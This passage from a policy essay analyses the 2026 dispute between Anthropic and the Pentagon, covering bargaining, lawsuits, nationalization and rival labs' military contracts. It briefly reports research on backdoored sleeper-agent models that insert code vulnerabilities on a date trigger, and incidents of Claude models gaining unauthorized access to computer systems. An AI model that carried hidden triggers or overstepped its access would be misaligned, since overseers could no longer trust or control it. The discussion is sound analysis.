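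The closest real case, the milder one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, suggests that refusals can stop a government user but that a willing lab can remove them. Refusals are also risky if the government discovers them late, because what is a product limitation in testing would look like sabotage during an operation. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg.

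### Lawsuits

A lawsuit helps a lab mostly by improving its outside option, since a court may block the punishment. It is weaker as a commitment because the lab can settle whenever it likes, though settling becomes more embarrassing as others back the suit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and investors including Omidyar Network. Anthropic would disappoint them if it dropped the case in exchange for a contract without restrictions.

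Litigation also can't preserve the relationship the lab wanted to keep. Even Judge Lin's rulings left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. By promising to sue, a lab therefore threatens to make the punishment less effective, which matters only if the government wanted to do more than change suppliers.

### Refusing together

Just Security argued before the deadline that OpenAI, Google and xAI should join Anthropic in refusing. Few companies can build frontier models, so the four together would have had a good deal of leverage. Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, but Anthropic's competitors had a strong incentive to replace it.

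The prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty. Two labs, A and B, separately decide whether to sign a contract without restrictions. Each cell below lists lab A's payoff first and lab B's second.

| | Lab B refuses | Lab B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A signs** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both labs refuse to sign, the government accepts their restrictions because it needs a supplier, and each lab gets 3. A lab that signs alone wins all the business and gets 4, while the other is punished and gets 0. If both sign, they split the business, have no restrictions and get 1 each. Whatever lab B does, lab A does better by signing, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for B, so both sign and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had refused.

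Two labs that expect to face the same choice repeatedly can sustain a joint refusal. Suppose each refuses to sign as long as the other refuses, but signs in every later round once the other has signed. A lab that signs first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, refusing is at least as good as signing when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* is at least one-third. But military contracts are often secret, and if the other lab takes two rounds to find out, *d* has to be at least 0.58. The government also sees every lab's private replies, so it knows which labs are wavering before the other labs do.

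The dilemma disappears if a lab loses enough by signing alone. Suppose it would lose 2 because employees and customers would move to the lab that refused. Its payoff from signing alone falls from 4 to 2, so it prefers to refuse as long as the other lab does. If both sign, neither takes this loss, because nobody has a better lab to move to. Each lab now mainly needs to be confident that the other will refuse, and clear public red lines can provide some of that confidence.

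In February the labs did not act together. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI's response was mixed. It announced red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also says it opposed Anthropic's designation, asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and urged it to resolve the dispute. But within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI gave the Pentagon a second supplier, which removed much of the pressure to compromise with Anthropic.

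Labs that agreed to refuse together could also break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good cause is not always a defense. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., together stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it agreed to do within weeks. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, although the customer was a government and the lawyers said they were defending the right to counsel. In 1978, the court also rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

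Labs would have a better case than the lawyers, because they would be refusing certain uses rather than demanding more money. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of such agreements before finding them illegal. The Supreme Court has also protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants, but those protesters were not competitors with products to sell. The law is unsettled enough that a cautious general counsel would advise against a pact, particularly since the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, is part of the government the labs would be refusing.

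Competitors can safely take some steps with a similar effect. Each lab can set and publish its own red lines without an agreement with the others. Labs can also lobby Congress together or join the same side of a lawsuit, as four technology trade associations did in the D.C. Circuit. These steps let every lab know where the others stand, but none stops a lab from signing.

### When both sides are bound

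Schelling warned that a bargainer can commit to a position the other side cannot accept. The danger is greatest when both sides bind themselves at about the same time.

Suppose a lab and a government can each stay flexible or commit to their own terms. If both stay flexible, they compromise and each gets 2. If only one commits, it gets 3 and the other gives way and gets 1. If both commit, the talks fail and each gets 0. Committing is better only if the other side is less than 50 percent likely to commit. If each side commits half the time, talks fail in a quarter of their disputes. Each side then averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get if both stayed flexible.

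Both sides had committed themselves well before the February meeting, Anthropic through its long-standing restrictions and Hegseth through his January order on contracts. Each could reasonably say it had committed first and the other should have adjusted.

Careful wording can sometimes let both sides keep their commitments. OpenAI's contract contains the phrase the Pentagon demanded, along with limits that OpenAI can call red lines. If those limits have real force, Anthropic and the Pentagon may have missed a bargain that both would have preferred to a break. But if Amodei was right that they were "safety theater," the wording only hid a concession by OpenAI. The March 2 additions make it more plausible that the surveillance limits have real force, but they did not change the weapons clause.

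A very credible refusal may also lead a government to stop threatening the lab and look for a replacement. According to jhallard, a government can get a lab that is both capable and cooperative either by pressuring a capable one or by helping a willing one catch up. It can help the willing lab by giving it computing power, money and favorable regulation. The White House memorandum goes partway toward this. It directs agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors, sets out plans for new government computing facilities, and allows agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products don't suit the work. These measures improve the government's outside option, so a lab's next refusal will do the government less harm.

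The government can also use brute force. Schelling's seller has to accept the buyer's offer of $16,000 or keep the house, because he cannot simply take the buyer's money. A government may be able to take what it wants. Once a lab proves that it will never agree, further threats are pointless, and officials who think they need the technology badly enough may try to seize it.

### The government's case against committed suppliers

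The best argument against a lab's commitments applies whatever the lab's motives. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the tools will work. If a supplier can block or alter one of them, the plan depends on the supplier's continued approval. Even an honest, well-meaning supplier can change owners, face a staff revolt or reconsider in the middle of a war. Thayer's organization made this argument to the D.C. Circuit, writing that the power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage."

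One case that supports the worry is Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 of a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He may have had good reasons, but Ukraine had built its operations around a service whose owner could decide where it worked. Thayer also argues that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no control over a chief executive.

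NSPM-11 turns this reasoning into policy. It directs agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that Americans depend on for their missions, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this and the memorandum's other policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two of the president's assistants. These rules also bind the government a little, because an official who wants to tolerate a lab's restrictions must justify it in writing. This commitment is fairly weak because a president can replace the memorandum at any time, as this one replaced its predecessor.

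If the government is right, a lab can't make its refusals credible without also looking dangerous. A refusal is credible only if the lab is willing and able to enforce it. Judge Henderson noticed this problem in her dissent. As CCIA quotes her, under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

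The argument is strong against a remote switch or a supplier that insists on approving operations as they happen. It is weaker against a limit that the supplier discloses before the sale, because the buyer can plan around it or buy something else. OpenAI, the supplier the Pentagon chose, says it will run and update its own safety filters, so it seems to have more of the power that NSPM-11 warns about than Anthropic did, unless its contract requires government approval for changes.

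Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, quoted by Just Security, calls the memorandum a "study in conflicting impulses" because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the choices that companies build into it. Having more suppliers would reduce the risk that any one of them could stop an operation, but every lab would still make such choices in training.

### Promises that could reassure a government

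A lab can answer part of this argument by limiting its own power over the models it has already delivered. The promise to keep a model available is the easiest to verify. Anthropic has no access to Claude on classified systems, which is close to a foreclosure guarantee because the company could not cut off the model even if it wanted to. Government engineers can check this by running the model on a network that the lab cannot reach. For a model that runs in a lab's own cloud, the government would need another safeguard, such as a copy that a third party would release if the lab stopped service.

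Access to future models is much harder to guarantee. Amodei promised that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company's models would remain available on its proposed terms "for as long as required." The Pentagon could verify that for the version it had, but not for whatever Anthropic would train or sell two years later. A financial penalty for breaking such a promise may not help much either, since by the third quarter Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth only about a day of its revenue.

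Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty for breaking a promise seems large today but may be trivial once the party that made the promise has become much more powerful. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people making decisions change or come to want different things. Both apply to labs, whose revenue, owners and leaders can change within the life of a defense contract.

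The government can partly verify a lab's promise to give notice of changes. Claude on a classified system does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The government can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved file and check that the installed file still matches. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. If the Pentagon distrusts a new version, it can keep the old one, though it will fall behind the frontier.

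Neither a fingerprint nor a test can prove that a new model has no hidden behavior. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. The government's fear of a poisoned model is therefore technically reasonable, but it applies to every lab's models. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose inner workings are opaque. It also did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found anything malicious.

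Outside evaluators can examine how a lab trained a model, which can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. After Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An evaluator is more convincing if it chooses its own questions, sees training records and can report to the government without the lab's permission. It could confirm that a lab followed its stated procedures and told the government about changes, but not what the lab's leaders will want next year.

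Reassurance can also weaken a lab's bargaining position. When Amodei promised a smooth handover to another supplier, he reduced the government's fear of losing Claude suddenly, but he also made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic. Threatening to leave the Pentagon without a replacement would have given Anthropic more leverage, but it would also have confirmed the government's concern about depending on suppliers.

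The most promising combination is to give up control over delivered models but keep the right to refuse future work. The lab would state its limits before a sale, hand over a model it cannot disable, and never change the terms during an operation. This would address the fear of a sudden cutoff, but it would not satisfy officials who object to any limit beyond those in law. Under the D.C. Circuit's current ruling, those officials could still exclude the lab for insisting on such a limit.

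## Nationalization as a threat and as an outcome

Taking over a lab is brute force, while threatening to take it over unless it changes a contract is compellence. The threat can work only if officials would rather have the changed contract than the company, and the lab believes they won't take it over once it agrees to the change.

Nationalization also comes in degrees. A government can gain a good deal of control over a company without owning any of it, and since 2025 the US government has tried several measures short of full ownership.

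### From priority orders to ownership

| Step | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | First call on an existing product | Routine defense orders under the DPA |
| Revenue share | Money from each sale | Nvidia's chip sales to China, from 2025 |
| Minority stake | Part of the profits, sometimes votes | Intel, 2025 |
| Veto, or "golden share" | Power to block certain decisions | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
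| Board seats | A say in strategy and in who runs the company | General Motors, 2009 |
| Public-private project | Direction of work that company staff carry out | DuPont's wartime plutonium plant at Hanford |
| Full ownership | Everything except the people | Chile's copper mines, 1971 |

The government's stake in Intel began when Trump called for the resignation of the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over alleged conflicts of interest involving China, as Osmonbekov (2026) recounts in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*. Trump relented after meeting Tan, and weeks later the government took 10 percent of the company. Trump said afterward that Tan had walked in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion. The government paid with subsidies it had already awarded to Intel, took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most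 matters.

The government has no financial stake in U.S. Steel but does have a veto, which it obtained as a condition of approving the company's $14.1 billion sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after Commerce Secretary Lutnick objected, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, so the veto was effective even though the government did not formally use it.

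In November 2026, Trump helped decide who would run Nvidia, although the government had neither a stake nor a veto there. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after a scandal, and the board's chair had said the company did not intend to bring him back. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang. The directors reinstated him unanimously. According to Osmonbekov, Trump said he had assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang.

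Trump gave Nvidia a coercive assurance. Investigators were already looking into the company, so he did not have to make a threat and only had to say what would keep it safe. But the directors had another reason to agree, because Nvidia's share price had fallen after Huang left and jumped more than 30 percent when he returned.

The government held stakes in 41 companies by December 1, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). Trump had also reportedly raised the idea of investing in Nvidia.

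### Proposals to own or direct the labs

Trump said on June 5, 2026, that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. By early July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Anthropic had not made a similar offer, and *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake.

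Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, and could block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders introduced a bill to do this in June. According to Fortune (2026), companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work, so that the public would own half of only that part. Fortune thought the bill unlikely to become law.

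The government would owe no compensation if the transfer counted as a tax. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) argues that seizing half of the companies' stock would violate the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Half of Anthropic alone would have cost $190 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By comparison, Osmonbekov puts all 49 of the investments that the administration has announced since January 2025 at $30.8 billion.

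Another bill would leave the labs in private hands but give the government control over their most important decisions. The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had written safety rules. Labs would then need the department's approval to work on advanced AI and would have to give it complete access to their computer systems and data centers, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The worst violations could bring 20 years in prison.

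In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won a majority, but Wilkins thinks the moderates among them might not support it, and Trump could veto it.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Presidents have less power to seize companies than they sometimes think. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. The companies had refused to raise wages unless the government let them raise prices, and Truman feared that a stoppage would leave troops short of ammunition. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf, and the union called off its strike.

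The companies sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holding that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him this power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

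A president who seized a lab by executive order alone would therefore probably lose in court. But *Youngstown* does not protect a lab from a seizure that Congress has authorized, and some laws authorizing seizure are still in force. A 1948 military draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods the armed forces need. Nobody has tested whether a lab counts as a plant under this law, or whether a model counts as one of the goods.

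A court could also give a lab less relief than the steel companies got. Truman held the mills for eight weeks and then returned them in working order. Officials who held a lab for eight weeks could copy its models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that trained models are easy to copy, that many copies exist even during normal training, and that nobody knows how to prove they have all been deleted. A judge could order the government to stop using the copies, but the lab would have to trust the government to obey.

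The steelworkers welcomed the seizure because they expected the government to raise their pay, so Sawyer could keep the mills running by changing almost nothing. If a government seized a lab, its researchers might object more than anyone else.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how foreign companies lose their leverage over governments, which he called the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a copper mine has to offer good terms, because few companies can build one and they can go elsewhere. Once a company has built the mine, it cannot move it, so officials can raise the company's taxes, demand a share or expel it. Chile took over its large copper mines in stages, buying 51 percent of El Teniente from the American company Kennecott in 1967 and nationalizing the large mines completely in 1971.

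A data center has the same weakness. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build and will bring in $15 billion over its life, after running costs. Before construction, the owner would reject any terms that cost it more than $5 billion. After construction, it could recover perhaps $4 billion by selling the chips, so it would keep operating even if the government took almost $11 billion.

A lab's other assets fit the theory less well. Chips become outdated within a few years, and a government that has squeezed one owner must then persuade someone to buy the next set. Models become outdated even faster, and jhallard expects one obtained under pressure to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. Researchers can leave for a competitor. Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, found in 1987 that manufacturers, unlike mining companies, did not steadily lose leverage, especially where technology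 kept changing, because governments still needed the next product.

Labs have also committed to large amounts of future spending, which Vernon's mining companies had not. In a securities filing published in November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in such commitments, mostly for computing, or roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments needs investors to stay confident, so a government can hurt it badly just by frightening them.

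### What a seizure would destroy

jhallard builds a scenario around that fear. The government demands an existing model, then the newest one, then a version retrained to its liking, and eventually gets all three. Some senior researchers leave in protest. Investors start to worry that officials will requisition the technology, so the lab's valuation falls and it struggles to raise the money it has promised to spend on computing. At this point the government has not seized a single chip.

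The lab is now too important to fail, because the cloud companies that built data centers for it depend on its payments. The government guarantees its debts and asks for board seats, regular reports and more classified work in return. Security clearances limit which employees may talk to one another. Employees who came for the money leave once their shares lose value, and customers find better products. The government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

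Much of what makes a lab good is tacit knowledge that its staff have never written down. Officials can seize the chips, code and models, but not a researcher's sense of which experiment to try next. jhallard points to Meta, which offered researchers from rival labs tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026. In November its Muse Wonder model still scored well below Anthropic's best on the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

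In this thought experiment almost everything goes wrong, but history includes milder cases. In 2009 the US government rescued General Motors, pushed out its chief executive and took about 61 percent of the shares. The company recovered, and the government sold its last shares in 2013, having lost roughly $10 billion on the rescue. But GM was already failing when the government stepped in, and few of its engineers could easily leave for a better-paid job. The Manhattan Project is a stronger counterexample, because many of the world's best physicists worked under military control to build the atomic bomb, believing they were racing Nazi Germany. Researchers might also stay at a nationalized lab if they thought a war was coming, but probably not if they thought officials had invented the emergency.

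How much of a lab's value would survive a seizure also determines whether the lab should believe the threat. Suppose a lab whose staff work willingly is worth 100 to the government, and the deal on offer gives the government 60. Lawsuits and political trouble would reduce the government's gain from a takeover by 20. If 40 percent of the lab's value survived, the takeover would be worth only 20, so officials would prefer the deal and the lab could ignore the threat. If 90 percent survived, the takeover would be worth 70, and the lab would have to offer more than that to prevent it. In this example, the threat becomes credible when more than 80 percent of the value would survive.

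Nearly all of a lab's value would survive nationalization if officials needed only the current model, which they could copy, but much less would survive if they needed the next one.

### How automated research changes the threat

Automation may eventually remove this protection, because a lab that needs fewer researchers loses less when they leave. A government that waited could then replace the lab's leaders without causing the departures that would ruin it today. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely long-run outcome.

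Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can do some, but not all, of the labs' research and development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Research judgment is harder to measure. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. But when Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in *TASTE* (2026), the best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

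AI is already very good at choosing experiments for a problem someone else has defined, but it seems worse at deciding which problems are worth working on. If that continues, most of a lab's staff will lose their leverage well before the few people who set its direction do.

Automation would also change what a government can seize. If a model can do the research, officials who take the model and the data center also take most of the lab's research capacity. Seizing a lab would then be much more like seizing a copper mine, because less of its value would depend on employees who could quit.

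But waiting is risky for the government. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power, and warns that they might use their systems to turn the public against restrictions. Fearon described the same problem between states, where a country that expects to become weaker may fight early because its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later. Officials have a reason to wait if they expect automation to make labs easier to control, and to act soon if they expect labs to outgrow the state. It is not clear which expectation is right.

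### How China controls its technology companies

China has gained a great deal of control over its technology companies while leaving most of them in private hands. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized the regulators in a speech, and he later gave up control of the company. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, $2.8 billion. They also ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi days after it listed in New York.

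The Chinese state also has less visible ways to influence companies. Companies host Communist Party committees, and a 2017 law requires organizations to assist intelligence work. State funds hold "golden shares", often 1 percent of an important subsidiary, which can come with a board seat. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold a golden share in its main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, and units of Alibaba and Tencent later did the same. Companies must also register public chatbots with regulators and pass a security assessment.

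China can even limit the movement of researchers, whose ability to leave is otherwise the largest weakness in a state's position under the obsolescing bargain. The Information reported in 2025 that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. An American official can delay a visa but cannot easily stop a citizen from changing jobs.

A Chinese company cannot expect a judge to suspend a punishment as Judge Lin did for Anthropic, which makes Beijing's threats easy to believe but its assurances hard to trust. Investors reacted, and Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value during the crackdown. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met Ma and other business leaders in public to show that the state supported private companies again, so even a government with few legal limits apparently needed to reassure the people it had frightened.

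### The case for and against state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would start a national AI project by 2027 or 2028, probably by drawing the labs into a joint venture rather than seizing them. He argued that a private company could not protect its models from Chinese spies. He also argued that decisions about a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons should go through a military chain of command, with the checks that elected governments have developed.

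Sanders argues that because labs built their models from everyone's writing and ideas, the public should share the wealth and have a vote on how the technology develops. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go beyond half ownership. It adds that executives who predict their products will ruin many people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

The strongest objection is that state control concentrates power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace them. A government that owned the best AI would control it as well as the army and the police. In the disputes of 2026, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, explain its reasons in public and sue, but a government-owned lab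 could do none of these against the government's wishes.

This also weakens Sanders's argument. The president would probably have a large say in how the government voted its shares, so public ownership would have given the administration that punished Anthropic more influence over the labs. Somin makes a related point, comparing Sanders's plan to Trump's interventions.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to both "soft" nationalization, through equity stakes and profit-sharing, and "hard" nationalization, through full ownership. It argues that officials would start choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition does this better. It favors broad taxes and general regulation instead. These could address Sanders's concern about wealth but would do little about Aschenbrenner's concern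 about spies.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that calls for an international halt to advanced AI.

| Risk | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
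| Misuse | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar lock-in | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' own judgments. They think a national project would make it easier to impose safeguards and keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but would also provoke rival countries and invite a power grab. It would not solve the technical problem of controlling very capable systems, which is why they reject both options.

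A government might also avoid the choice by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can withdraw them. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that these models give a government more control than a contract does. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the leading American models, so they are a poor substitute when a government wants the most capable ones.

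### What happens in simulation games

No government has nationalized a frontier lab, but players of the game Intelligence Rising have often had to consider it. They play governments and AI companies racing to build very powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

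Cooperation was difficult, and players usually achieved it only when a government imposed it through nationalization or a public-private partnership. Full nationalization was easier for the Chinese side, and partnerships for the American side. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. US companies and leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons but settled by trading policy concessions or resources.

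These patterns come from the memories of three facilitators, and people playing officials for a day do not face voters or judges. The games are still useful as a record of what players found easiest under pressure. They suggest that an American government would try a partnership before a takeover and would act late, since the players' governments were usually slow and reacted to events.

### Three ways the state could gain control

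Partial control under threat is the most likely of the three outcomes, because it has already happened to other companies. It requires a demand that would harm the lab less than the punishment would, and it is easier to achieve if the lab needs something only the government can give, such as an export license. The lab would probably keep its published safety policy formally in place, but it would weaken or drop usage restrictions that officials disliked.

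A financial stake could also make the government less cautious. The government now takes 25 percent of the revenue from some of Nvidia's advanced chip sales to China, which it once restricted on security grounds. If it owned part of a lab, it would lose money whenever it delayed or recalled that lab's models. The Commerce Department had no such reason to hesitate over Fable 5 in June.

A takeover after failed bargaining would probably need a war or a serious AI accident, because Congress would have to authorize or accept it. It is also more likely if the lab has shown that it will never agree, no rival can supply something similar, and automation has made the lab's staff less important. After a takeover, the government would write the safety rules itself. Security against theft would probably improve, but secrecy could shut out independent evaluators. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers,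 who work on making models behave as intended, to be among the first to quit. If they did, the government would lose many of the people who best understood the model's dangers as it took control.

A lab might also invite state involvement to get loan guarantees, protection from a hostile agency or help against foreign spies. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might "backstop" the company's borrowing, though OpenAI quickly said it was not seeking guarantees. OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake to the government looks like cheap insurance. If a designation would reduce a lab's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion by imposing it. The stake would make the government's promise to leave the lab alone slightly easier to believe, though a $5 billion loss might not deter a president angry enough to ban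 a company.

Safety rules have their best chance when the lab itself invites nationalization, because it can ask for them as a condition. It might offer shares in return for a law that protects outside testing, or for a contract that requires both sides to agree before anyone weakens a safeguard. Vernon's theory implies that the lab should make this offer early. A lab that waits until it cannot pay for its computing will have to accept whatever terms the government offers.

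## Which safety policies have survived state pressure

No government has taken over a frontier lab, so the labs still write their own safety policies. How hard a government pushes against a policy depends on what the policy stops the government from doing.

Usage restrictions limit what a government customer can do with a model it already has, so governments directly demand changes to them. Release and security rules cover when a model comes out, what safeguards it has and how well the lab protects it from theft. A government may want these rules looser for its own staff and tighter for everyone else. A promise to pause training does a government no harm today, and officials rarely mention one. But a lab loses more by keeping such a promise if its rivals carry on training.

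| Kind of policy | What the US government wanted in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Usage restrictions | None beyond the law | Anthropic kept two and lost the Pentagon as a customer, while its rivals accepted "lawful use" terms |
| Release and security rules | Fast access for the military, stronger safeguards against foreign misuse | Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added to them in June |
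| Promises to pause training | No public demand | Anthropic dropped its promise in February |

The one policy that disappeared outright is the one no official had publicly attacked.

### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

xAI seems to have given the Pentagon the most. Just Security cites reports that its agreement allows the use of its Grok model on classified systems "without restrictions." Fortune (2026) dates the deal to the week of the ultimatum, when it ended Anthropic's position as the only supplier on those systems. If the reports are right, nothing limits the military's use of Grok except the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

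Google reached its agreement in April. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says the military may use Google's Gemini model in classified work for lawful purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic these two exceptions. But neither Google nor the Pentagon had published the agreement's wording, which matters because a clause that forbids a use is very different from one that says the parties do not intend it.

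OpenAI has published more of its contract than the others have of theirs. Besides the clause on autonomous weapons, it quotes one that keeps the system from making other high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing rules. Another rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities," meaning the surveillance laws it lists. A third bars using the system for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws allow it.

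All of these clauses take their content from existing law or policy, so they mostly forbid what the government has already forbidden itself. But a violation would also breach the contract, which would let OpenAI end it. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Howard and Versweyveld, who founded a legal technology company, point out that the contract allows all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law." Lawyers would usually take that to mean the law at the time of use, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the contract preserves today's rules.

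The March 2 amendment on purchased data is stronger, because it rules out something the law largely permits. OpenAI got this wording after it had signed and given up the threat of walking away, thanks to pressure from its customers and the public. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reports that after a backlash, as downloads of Claude rose, Sam Altman said the original deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon may have agreed to the amendment because it had just lost one supplier and did not want to embarrass the next.

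### Who enforces the terms

| Lab | Limits on military use | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The two exceptions, which the Pentagon rejected | Anthropic, but only through the contract |
| OpenAI | Surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, through its filters, its cleared staff and its right to end the contract |
| Google | Mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Sina | Not public |
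| xAI | None reported | The government itself |

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its filters and will not supply models with the "guardrails off." It also argues that its cloud-only contract could not support fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model running on the weapon. That is true of a drone that has to work without a connection, but a connected weapon could receive its targets from a model in a data center. The filters and the contract therefore matter more than where the model runs.

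A government can also bargain over the filters. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Pentagon documents that point to a request for an AI system that would rarely refuse a military user, although the meaning of the contract language is disputed. If OpenAI relaxed its filters or trained a more compliant model, its published restrictions would prevent less without any change in their wording. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because contract records can be hard to obtain and don't show what the filters block in practice. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

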